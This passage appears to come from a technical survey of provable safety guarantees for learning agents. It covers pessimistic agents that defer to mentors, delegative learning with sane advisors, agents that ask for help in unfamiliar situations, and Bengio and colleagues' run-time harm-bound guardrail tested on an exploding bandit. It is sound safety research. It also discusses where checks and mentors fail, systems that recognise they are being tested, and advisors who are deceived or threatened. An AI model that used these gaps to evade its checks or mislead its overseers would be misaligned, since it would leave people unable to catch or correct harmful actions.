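Diffractor and Vanessa found few general theorems of this kind for reinforcement learning. Even for a learner that only observes, the best result they found, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, assumes some regularity in the true environment's long-run behavior. Appel and Kosoy describe another approach, which accepts a steady loss at each step proportional to the distance between the environment and the model class. Such bounds typically require a model that is approximately right in every state, but realistic approximations are often accurate only in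 a limited region. This is a serious weakness for safety, because the untested actions tend to lie outside that region.

Another option is to add hypotheses when the old ones fit badly. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* examines a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn for doing this during learning. The proposal loses the usual guarantee that, if the true hypothesis is available, the learner's predictions merge with the truth, although a modified version keeps a form of it. In the lever example, a new hypothesis with the right gauge and a lethal lever would help only if someone added it before the agent pulled the lever. But if the designer adds a zero-reward copy with each new model, in at least the proportion $c$, the copies keep their share of the posterior and the derivation above still applies.

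### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

A hypothesis can be partial. "The gauge reads 1 with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, which may change from step to step" is true of the gauge in the example, although it gives no exact probability. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor), uses such partial hypotheses. Each one is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its lowest expected value over the set. The realizability assumption then becomes much weaker, because it requires only that at least one of these partial hypotheses be true.

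Updating such a set is harder than it looks. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent considers two environments possible and assigns them no probabilities. In the first, the reward is 1 if the agent names the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the second, the reward after tails is 0.5 whatever the agent says, while the reward after heads is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

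Before the toss, the best plan is to always say "tails". This earns an average of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. The plan to say "heads" after heads and "tails" after tails earns 1 in the first environment but only 0.25 in the second. If the coin then lands heads and the agent considers only the rewards still to come, either answer could earn 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

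The infra-Bayesian update solves this by also recording what the agent would have earned on average if the coin had landed tails. Saying "tails" after tails contributes 0.5 to the average in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With these amounts added back, the worst case is again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads". Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps no such record. If both environments were in its top set and no later reward were possible, its worst-case value after heads would be 0, and it would ask the mentor.

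Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for agents with partial hypotheses. In each round, the agent chooses an action $a$ and makes an observation. A hypothesis $M$ assigns to each action a set of probability distributions, and the environment may pick any of them, even in response to what the agent did earlier. If $f^M(a)$ is the lowest expected reward that $M$ allows for the action $a$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

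$$T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

for the worst environment that is consistent with $M$. The agent is therefore compared with the reward that a true partial hypothesis can guarantee, not with the best policy for the complete environment.

In the betting example, the range from 0.5 to 0.7 guarantees only 0.45 for a bet, so the agent can be sure of no more than the 0.5 it gets for doing nothing. A narrower hypothesis, with a range from 0.58 to 0.62, guarantees 0.506 for a bet. If the agent's class contained this hypothesis and the agent had low regret for every hypothesis in the class, it would learn to earn about 0.506 or more. It would get most of the benefit of the bet without having a model that gives the probability as 0.6.

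Appel and Kosoy obtain a bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ for learning in repeated episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles this bound, whereas an earlier bound grew with $T^{2/3}$. Appel and Kosoy also improve the bound for a simpler problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. Kosoy (2024) had already proved regret bounds for problems of this type in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. Appel and Kosoy do not show that a computer could run the newer algorithm efficiently, so the practical problem remains unsolved.

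Working implementations are still small. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe theirs as the first proof of concept in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It handles decision problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so no action can have lasting consequences. It stores only the extreme points of each set of distributions, since the worst case always occurs at one of them. In an environment with unknown probabilities, they report that its worst-case regret is lower than that of classical learning agents.

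In both infra-Bayesianism and Cohen and Hutter's theory, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. Cohen and Hutter deal with traps and assume realizability. Infra-Bayesianism relaxes realizability, but its regret bounds do not by themselves prevent an agent from entering a trap. If each pull of a lever adds 0.5 to the regret and the next round starts afresh, a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ allows 200 pulls in 10,000 rounds. That is acceptable while the agent learns about a lever that wastes time, but not if the lever kills.

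The two approaches might be combined, since they share the worst-case rule. Even then, the agent would need outside help with some decisions. A partial hypothesis that leaves out what is behind the two doors is true, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer either one. Some other guarantees rely on the mentor for this knowledge and assume that the agent can learn the mentor's policy. The designer then needs a suitable class of hypotheses about a person instead of about the whole world.

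## The mentor: why a cautious agent needs help and what the help must be like

A mentor's time is valuable, so a designer would prefer an agent that needs little or no help. Two impossibility theorems limit how much that help can be reduced. One concerns agents that learn only from their own trials, and the other concerns agents that ask for help too rarely.

### An agent that has to try everything

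Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as is still possible in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. They proved that for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or lose access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, it ends up either destroyed or, as they put it, incapacitated.

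Suppose a mine contains a lever that causes an explosion with probability 0.001 each time someone pulls it, and the agent keeps getting opportunities to pull it. The agent pulls it three times, gains nothing and never pulls it again. A second environment is identical until the fourth pull, after which it gives a reward of 1 forever. Because the agent never makes that pull, it has the same experience in both environments. In the second, however, it could get a value of 1 by pulling the lever at any opportunity, while the value of its own policy stays below 1 by some margin. Its value therefore never approaches the best attainable there, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal.

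An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore pull the lever infinitely often. After 10,000 pulls, the chance of no explosion is about 0.0045%, and it goes to 0 as the pulls continue. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument one step at a time to cover any sequence of actions that a program can generate.

The second environment is the same as the zero-reward copy, except that the reward after the action is perfect instead of zero. It drives this agent towards the lever, while the zero-reward copy holds the pessimistic agent back.

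The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. They add that the result also holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. The word "incapacitated" is stronger than the mathematics requires, since it also covers an agent that has only dismantled the lever that would set off an explosion. Cohen and colleagues defend the word for an agent that has lost every means of destroying itself, because a person or an autopilot in that position would have lost most of its other abilities too.

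The theorem doesn't apply to every learning agent, because an ordinary Bayesian agent can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The prior probability that it gives 0 forever is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the action will ever give 1 is only 1/103. Another attempt would then have a value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying and won't find out if the action starts giving 1 at step 200.

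Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching, and when it acts for itself it maximises its average expected reward. Its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring goes to 0. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and each of three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred on about 7% of steps.

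Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts for itself, it may generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself while trying to earn reward. The pessimistic agent's worst-case rule addresses this danger.

### An agent that asks too rarely

Even an agent with a perfect mentor can fail if it asks too few questions. Plaut and colleagues show this in a model with $T$ rounds. In each round the agent sees an input describing its situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who then acts. The payoff is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of surviving all $T$ rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a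 catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Some link between situations is necessary, or an answer about one would be useless in the next. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$ and $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the payoff of action $a$, then for all inputs $x$ and $x'$

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

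The action the mentor would take in a similar situation is almost as good as the one the mentor would take here. The loss is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption isn't enough, because if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret still goes to 1 as $T$ grows. In the worst case, then, the mentor would certainly survive, but the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

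The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many short sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. With $L=1$ and 10,000 sections, the wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent faces a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and about 900,000 inputs fall in them. The agent has to guess on these inputs and is wrong about half the time, so it takes roughly 450,000 small risks. Its chance of surviving them all is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

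The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. With a million sections, each wrong action would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least 61%. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than $T$.

This result is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's agent also asking less and less often. They fix the environment and the mentor first and then let time run without limit, whereas Plaut and colleagues let the mentor's policy become more complicated as $T$ grows. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, extra complexity typically calls for a higher β and can make it defer for longer.

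### An advisor who never enters a trap

The obvious way around the second theorem is to limit what the mentor might be like. Kosoy does this in delegative reinforcement learning, where the agent can delegate an action to an advisor and watch the result. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe. The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's policy.

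In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that destroy long-term value and must have a probability greater than some fixed ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long term. Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane. An advisor who chooses at random in a state where every action is safe can still qualify.

From time to time, the agent samples a hypothesis from its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under *every* hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

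In the two-door problem, the agent has two hypotheses. Heaven is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and in both the advisor always opens the door to heaven. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates. The advisor opens the left door, which had probability 0 under the second hypothesis. The agent therefore rules that hypothesis out, and it is in heaven after a single request.

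The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so it takes a small, calculated risk of discarding the true one. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy for the true environment, so the agent can perform far better than an advisor who is only safe and occasionally right. If $\alpha=1-\gamma$, where γ is the discount factor, the loss of value is of order $\alpha^{1/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $\alpha^{-1/4}$. For α = $10^{-8}$, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 million steps, the loss is of order 0.01 and the number of delegations is of order 100.

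Both figures leave out factors that can be large. The bound on the loss also grows with $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. Offsetting this would require making α smaller by a factor of $10^{12}$. The designer must also know how the advisor would behave under each hypothesis, so realizability has to hold for a person as well as the environment.

### An advisor who cannot stop the catastrophe alone

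A sane advisor has to be more competent than the definition suggests. Suppose a dam has a small chance of collapsing every day until someone repairs it. Each day of delay then reduces long-term value, so a sane advisor must already be taking the best route to a repair. Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* calls a version of this requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". It also points out that an AI system meant to prevent catastrophes would be of little use to an advisor who could already avoid them all.

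Kosoy's later model relaxed the requirement. In it, some states are dangerous, meaning that a catastrophe can happen at any step until someone removes the threat. In these states, the advisor is allowed to lose a little value at each step, at roughly the rate at which catastrophes occur. The advisor must still have some chance of taking the right action, and must be sane once the danger is over.

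In her example, entering a binary code of $n$ digits removes the threat. The advisor types digits at random, but confirms the right code with a fixed probability and almost never confirms a wrong one. With $n=100$ and a catastrophe rate of $n^{-5}$, or $10^{-10}$ per step, anyone who knew the code could enter it at a total risk of about $10^{-8}$. The advisor alone would need on the order of $2^{100}$ steps, so a catastrophe would almost certainly happen first. The agent has a finite list of possible codes, so it can enter one and let the advisor decide whether to confirm it.

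An advisor who can recognise a solution but not find one may therefore be enough. The guarantee is weak, though, because the bound on the agent's probability of failure is of order $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ digits, which is about 0.3 for a hundred digits and falls to 0.01 only at a hundred million.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues don't need hypotheses about the environment. Their agent needs a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a way to measure how far the current input is from earlier ones. The class must also be simple enough to learn. A common measure of its complexity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible combination of two actions. Rules of the form "take a biopsy if the spot is larger than $c$" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule takes a biopsy of a small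 spot and leaves a larger one alone. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be somewhat spread out, so that an adversary can't aim them exactly at the cases the agent is unsure about. Requiring a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, removes this condition but excludes even the biopsy rules if size varies continuously.

The agent keeps a weight for each policy in the class and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It uses these weights to propose an action, then looks for an earlier input close to the current one for which the mentor chose that same action. If there is none, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning.

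For example, suppose the agent reads X-rays and the mentor takes a biopsy of any spot 6 mm or larger. An input is familiar if it is within 0.5 mm of a suitable record. This example leaves out the random questions.

| Spot | Proposed action | Nearest record with that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 mm | wait | none | asks; the mentor waits |
| 3.3 mm | wait | 3.0 mm | waits |
| 9.0 mm | biopsy | none | asks; the mentor takes a biopsy |
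| 5.8 mm | biopsy | 9.0 mm | asks; the mentor waits |
| 6.1 mm | wait | 5.8 mm | waits, though the mentor would take a biopsy |

The last decision is a mistake, but local generalization limits the harm. If $L$ is 0.01 per millimetre, waiting with this spot raises the risk of a fatal outcome by at most 0.3 percentage points, because the mentor waited with a spot only 0.3 mm smaller. The distance rule keeps any mistake from adding more than 0.5 points, and the policy weights keep the number of mistakes low.

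When each input consists of $n$ numbers, the regret over $T$ rounds is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. As $T$ grows, the total probability of a catastrophe therefore approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question goes to 0. For $n=1$ and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bounds are about 14% for the regret and 100,000 for the number of questions, or one round in ten.

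In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization with a similar case. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the situation would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs correct distances, but it doesn't need to know this description or the value of $L$. If the distance measures size and ignores density, a dense 3.2 mm spot will wrongly look familiar, and the agent won't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that recognising unfamiliar inputs perfectly is a major open problem.

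### From survival to reward

An agent can survive without accomplishing anything, so the later paper also covers reward. It allows infinitely many states and actions with permanent effects, with no resets. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and follow separate paths, and the regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret includes all the reward the agent misses by not being in heaven.

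Plaut and colleagues reach their guarantee through a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a solution of an easier problem into a solution of a harder one. The orders of magnitude are easy to follow for $n=1$, $L=1$ and $T=10^8$ steps, if we leave out constants and logarithms:

1. They start with an algorithm that learns the mentor's action after every step and makes very few mistakes. They let it learn from a random sample of $T^{3/4}$ steps, which is a million. Since it sees only one step in a hundred, it may make up to about 100 mistakes.
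2. They add the rule of asking in unfamiliar states, with a distance limit of $T^{-1/2}$, or 0.0001. Each mistake then adds at most 0.0001 to the risk of a catastrophe, and all of them together add at most 0.01.
3. They show that the same algorithm also earns reward. By local generalization, a mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.0001. Even if that affected all later reward, the expected loss would be at most $0.0001\times10^8$, or 10,000. A hundred mistakes cost at most a million, which is 1% of the highest possible total.

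The third step needs no change to the algorithm because the agent never looks at payoffs. Its behaviour satisfies the survival bound for every payoff function that obeys local generalization, including those that describe how likely an action is to lead to bad states.

The logarithm omitted from the first step is about 14, so the loss in this example is closer to 14% than 1%. In general, both the regret and the number of questions are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, apart from logarithms. Plaut and colleagues admit that this is "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. The share of steps with a question falls to 1% after $10^8$ steps for $n=1$, and after $10^{44}$ steps for $n=10$. They expect that a set of recorded demonstrations could improve the bounds a lot, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space of situations with its own questions.

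### What each guarantee assumes

| | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues, survival | Plaut and colleagues, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | may depend on the whole history | finitely many observable states | a sequence of inputs | possibly infinitely many observable states |
| What the agent must have | a model class with the truth and the zero-reward copies | a finite list of joint hypotheses, one of them true | a learnable class with the mentor's policy, and correct distances | the same |
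| Mentor | no condition for the safety theorem, which doesn't cover the mentor's own actions | never enters a trap and is sometimes optimal | sets the standard for survival | sets the standard for reward |
| Guarantee | the agent is probably never the first to cause a given event | value close to the best possible | survival almost as likely as the mentor's | average reward close to the mentor's |
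| Rate of asking | goes to 0, with no finite bound | about $\alpha^{-1/4}$ requests in total | a share of about $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ | a share of about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ |

Cohen and Hutter allow the most general environments and are the only ones who don't bound how long the mentor has to work. The others get their bounds by assuming that the agent can observe the full state or that nearby situations call for similar actions. Neither assumption is safe in a complex environment, where the most important facts may be hidden.

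### When the mentor makes mistakes

A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds without one. An agent with a regret of 0.01 relative to that mentor is then guaranteed only a 36% chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

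Cohen and Hutter's theorem puts no condition on the mentor, but this only shifts the risk to the mentor. A mentor with a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe when the agent defers for a hundred steps is practically certain to cause one if the agent defers for billions of years. The theorem would still hold, because the agent didn't cause the catastrophe.

A mentor's most dangerous mistakes are those that happen to cause no harm at the time. Suppose an advisor takes a shortcut that has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, and nothing happens. Kosoy's agent assumes that the advisor is sane, so it concludes that the shortcut is safe. If it then uses the shortcut a thousand times, it has about a 0.004% chance of avoiding disaster. The pessimistic agent can make the same error, because its theorem stops protecting against an event once the mentor has caused it. A designer could add hypotheses in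 which the advisor is sometimes reckless, but Kosoy's proof would no longer apply, because it requires a sane advisor in every hypothesis.

### When the mentor cannot judge the situation

A mentor may avoid danger without understanding it. Cohen and colleagues expect that in complex environments, people will never carry out some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar. The same people might not recognise the danger if a machine proposed such a sequence. Cohen and colleagues therefore prefer a mentor who demonstrates actions to one who approves them, unless the mentor can be trusted to spot risky actions as they arise.

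Demonstration works less well when the agent hands control to the mentor partway through a task. An agent that runs a power grid might reach a combination of switch settings that no engineer has seen, although each setting is familiar. If it then asks for help, the engineer's usual response may cause a blackout. All these theorems take the mentor's policy as given in every situation, including those the agent creates, but none of them guarantees that the mentor is competent in those situations.

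Kosoy's earlier post deals with part of this problem by allowing "corrupt" states, in which both the advisor and the reward signal become unreliable. Deceiving or threatening the advisor could lead to such a state. The advisor must never enter one from an uncorrupted state, and the agent learns to stay out by taking only actions that the advisor might take. In Cohen and Hutter's theory, the event to avoid could be the agent moving into a situation that its mentor can't judge. The agent would then probably ask one step earlier, while the mentor still understood the situation. But this works only if a fast enough program can recognise the limits of a person's understanding from the history.

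### When the answer comes too late

In all of these models, the mentor acts in the same step in which the agent asks for help. But if a driver needs two seconds to take over a car moving at 30 metres per second, the car travels 60 metres first. The agent must choose an action during that time, even if the action is to do nothing. When the pessimistic agent defers because every policy has a worst-case value of 0, that includes policies of waiting or braking, so the theorem doesn't identify a safe action for those two seconds.

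The agent could ask for help earlier. Cohen and colleagues, reviewing older methods, mention one that asks when the agent may soon run out of familiar states. For the pessimistic agent, the event to avoid would be entering a situation where it will need help before help can arrive. To recognise that event, a program would have to predict the agent's future requests, which may take more computing time than the theorem allows.

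The delay could grow as the rate of requests falls toward zero. A driver who has to take over once an hour stays alert, but one who hasn't touched the wheel for a month may need much longer than two seconds to respond. In the models, however, mentors respond equally well no matter how rarely the agent asks.

The designer can instead make each step long enough for a person to answer. This is practical for decisions about waste disposal or medical treatment, but not for driving. Longer steps also slow learning. At one step per minute, the 100 million steps in the example above would take 190 years.

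## A run-time check on each action: the Bayesian harm bound and its test

A computer can check a proposed action much faster than a person can take over. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues designed in 2024 and revised in 2025 checks each proposed action and blocks any whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold $C$. The caution parameter, α, is part of the guardrail, not the agent.

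Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues for a check at run time because tests before deployment are only spot checks. They can reveal a problem, but passing them doesn't show that the system is safe, because the system may meet other conditions later or recognise that it is being tested. A run-time check evaluates each action the agent proposes.

Unlike the pessimistic agent, the checker needs a definition of harm. Each of its theories is a world-model that also gives a probability of harm for every situation and action. For example, a theory might predict that running the pump fast has a 20% chance of flooding the village, and that a flood has a 50% chance of harming someone. The theory's probability of harm for running the pump fast is then 10%.

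### A committee with one right member

Suppose ten experts judge an action. Their theories fit the data equally well and one is right, but nobody knows which. Nine experts put the probability of harm at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is 5.9%, so a checker that blocks an action only when the average exceeds 10% allows this one. If the tenth expert is right, the action has a 50% chance of causing harm. A checker that applies the same threshold to the highest estimate can't make this mistake, because the highest estimate is always at least as high as the right expert's.

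Real theories differ in credibility. If the checker blocked an action whenever any theory with positive probability predicted harm, some far-fetched theory would be enough to block almost any action. The checker has to ignore such theories without ignoring the true one.

This is easiest when the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, like tosses of one coin. The checker multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm the theory predicts, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. With probability 1, there is some number of observations $N$ after which this estimate is never below the true probability of harm (Proposition 3.3).

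The true theory eventually becomes the most probable one and stays there. From then on, another theory can have a higher product of posterior and predicted harm probability only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. Before then, the checker's estimate can be too low. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.3 and predicts harm with probability 0.5, while a rival has a posterior of 0.7 and predicts harm with probability 0.3. The products are 0.15 and 0.21, so the checker picks the rival and estimates the probability of harm as 0.3 instead of 0.5.

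The designer can't know $N$ in advance. Each observation raises the log odds of the truth against a rival theory by, on average, the KL divergence between them. If a coin is fair and the rival gives heads a probability of 51%, the log odds grow by about 0.0002 per toss. If the rival starts out 1,000 times as probable as the truth, the truth typically needs about 35,000 tosses to overtake it. If the rival instead gives heads a probability of 50.1%, the truth needs about 3.5 million tosses.

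Proposition 3.3 also assumes that no two theories make the same predictions about the data. This excludes a case that matters for safety, where two theories agree about everything the agent has seen and disagree only about the harm from an untried action. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, since its actions affect what it sees next.

### The theories that get a veto

For more general data, Bengio and colleagues define a set of plausible theories. They rank the theories from the most to the least probable. If $\tau^n$ is the theory in position $n$ and $D_t$ is the data up to step $t$, the set is

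$$\mathcal{T}^{\alpha}_t=\Big\{\tau^n:\; w(\tau^n\mid D_t)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\tau^m\mid D_t)\Big\}.$$

A theory is in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose five theories have posteriors of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and α is 0.1. The third theory is in, because 0.10 is more than a tenth of 0.95. The fourth is out, because 0.04 is less than a tenth of 0.99. With α = 0.03, the fourth would also be in. A smaller α therefore makes the checker more cautious.

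Proposition 4.5 requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory $\tau^*$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every step $t$ and for every situation and proposed action $x$:

$$\mathrm{P}(\text{harm}\mid D_t,\tau^*,x)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}^{\alpha}_t}\mathrm{P}(\text{harm}\mid D_t,\tau,x).$$

The proof uses Ville's inequality, which implies that the true theory's posterior probably never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set, because the sum in the set's definition is at most 1. The true theory therefore probably stays in the set, and while it does, the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

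Bengio and colleagues show by example that the true theory's posterior can fall this far. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and assigns the first observation a probability of 1%, while its only rival assigns that observation 100%. If the observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.0001. If the two theories assign the same probabilities to all later observations, the posterior stays there.

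They also prove a simpler bound that doesn't use the set. As with independent data, it uses the highest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted probability of harm, but here that product is divided by δ times the true theory's prior. Suppose that prior is 1/1,024, δ is 0.1, and a theory with almost all of the posterior predicts harm with probability 0.5. The bound is then about 5,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Using the set gives a much tighter bound, but the set is harder to compute than the posterior alone.

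The guarantee limits the risk of each action but not the total risk. If the threshold $C$ is 0.1 and every action has a 10% risk, the probability of disaster within 25 steps is about 93%, even if the checker never underestimates the risk.

### Comparing α with β

The parameter α plays the same role as $1-\beta$ in Cohen and Hutter's theorem. A model is always in the pessimistic agent's top set if its posterior is above $1-\beta$, and a theory is always in the checker's set if its posterior is at least α. Both thresholds must be small compared with the prior of the truth, which the designer doesn't know.

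The pessimistic agent's condition also contains the factor $c_E$, the relative prior of the zero-reward copy. The checker's condition doesn't, because the checker predicts harm directly and doesn't need a zero-reward copy to discourage it. But the true theory must include the right account of harm. If that account is complicated, it will usually have a small prior, which may make the checker's condition harder to meet, as a small $c_E$ does for the pessimistic agent.

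The two rules differ more when there are many improbable models. The top set must keep adding models until their total probability exceeds β, even if each one is negligible, while the checker's rule can leave them all out. The earlier example had one model for every step at which reward might stop forever. The pessimistic agent counted the doubtful models together, so with $1-\beta=8.5\times10^{-24}$ it had to defer for more than three billion years.

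With the checker's rule and $\alpha=8.5\times10^{-24}$, the same agent would defer for only about 11 years, though neither paper includes this calculation. Each doubtful model would count separately, and its weight shrinks like $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof would still hold, since it requires only that the zero-reward copy be in the set whenever its posterior is above the threshold.

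### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the check on a bandit problem small enough for exact calculation. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Their version has ten arms, each with ten features that are either 0 or 1. The agent knows the features but not which ones count toward the reward. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines that, and an arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its features and the hidden list have a 1. The actual reward varies around this average according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

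The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds the average reward of the best arm. The explosion kills the agent and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 25 steps. The most profitable arm is therefore also the most dangerous, with a 50% chance of exploding at each pull. Because the averages are whole numbers, the other risks follow from the normal distribution:

| Average reward below the best arm's | Risk per pull | Risk in 25 pulls |
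|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 99% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3% |

The agent starts by giving equal probability to each of the $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible hidden lists, and updates the probabilities after every reward. It chooses arms at random but favors those with a higher expected reward. If one arm's expected reward is 2 higher than another's, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

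Before each choice, a checker removes every arm whose estimated risk is above $C$. If no arm is left, the episode ends. The experiment compared four ways of estimating the risk:

- The "cheating" checker uses the true probability of an explosion, which no real checker could know.
- The averaging checker uses the average over all hidden lists, weighted by their posteriors.
- The checker from Proposition 3.3 uses the list with the highest product of posterior and harm. Its assumptions are false here, because the agent's choices change over time and different lists can make the same predictions.
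- The checker from Proposition 4.5 uses the highest risk in the set defined by α.

Over 10,000 episodes, the cheating checker prevented all deaths when $C$ was small enough, but at $C=0.1$ a moderately high share of agents died. This is because a threshold of 0.1 excludes the two most dangerous kinds of arm but allows those with a 2.3% risk (see the table above). An agent that pulled only those arms would die in 44% of episodes.

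The averaging checker also prevented all deaths at small values of $C$. At larger values, its agents died slightly more often and earned somewhat less than the cheating checker's.

The checker from Proposition 4.5 rarely rejected an arm when α was close to 1, so many agents died early and earned little reward. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, even when $C$ was large, so few agents died but they also earned little. At intermediate values it did about as well as simple averaging. The checker from Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the one from Proposition 4.5 with a low α.

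So the experiment doesn't show that a worst-case check is better than an average. But the setup favours averaging, because the hidden list is drawn from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior, and averages are most reliable when the prior is correct. A single dissenting hypothesis matters more when the prior gives too little weight to the truth, which the experiment didn't test.

### What the theorem guarantees for the bandit

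The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so Proposition 4.5 requires α to be below δ/1,024. For a given α, the probability that the checker never underestimates a risk is therefore at least

$$1-1024\,\alpha.$$

| α | Guaranteed probability of no underestimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | none (the formula gives −101) |
| 0.001 | none (−0.02) |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 |

The guarantee begins only when α falls below 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. The checker's behaviour also changes at this value. Before the first pull, all lists are equally probable, so the list in position $n$ has a share of $1/n$ of the total probability of the first $n$ lists. With α = 0.1, the set contains only the first ten lists, which depend on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule and probably don't include the true list. The set contains all 1,024 lists only if α is at most 1/1,024.

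But then the checker has to consider, for every arm, a list in which exactly that arm's features produce reward. If that list were true, no other arm would have a higher average reward, and this one would explode half the time. A checker that gives serious weight to all these lists may therefore reject every arm before the agent has pulled any. The episode then ends, and the agent never gets the data that would rule out the false lists. Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn from its mentor in this situation, but the bandit has no mentor.

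Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the checker's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For this test, the agent chose arms with equal probability, and there were no rejections or deaths. At large values of α, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. This is a weak result, because the guaranteed minimum frequency is negative at those values and any frequency would exceed it.

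The measured frequency also differs from the probability in the theorem, because the experiment counted how often single estimates were high enough, while the theorem concerns the probability that the checker never underestimates at any step. If 99% of estimates are high enough and an episode involves 25 of them, up to a quarter of episodes could contain at least one underestimate. If the errors were independent, the share would be 22%.

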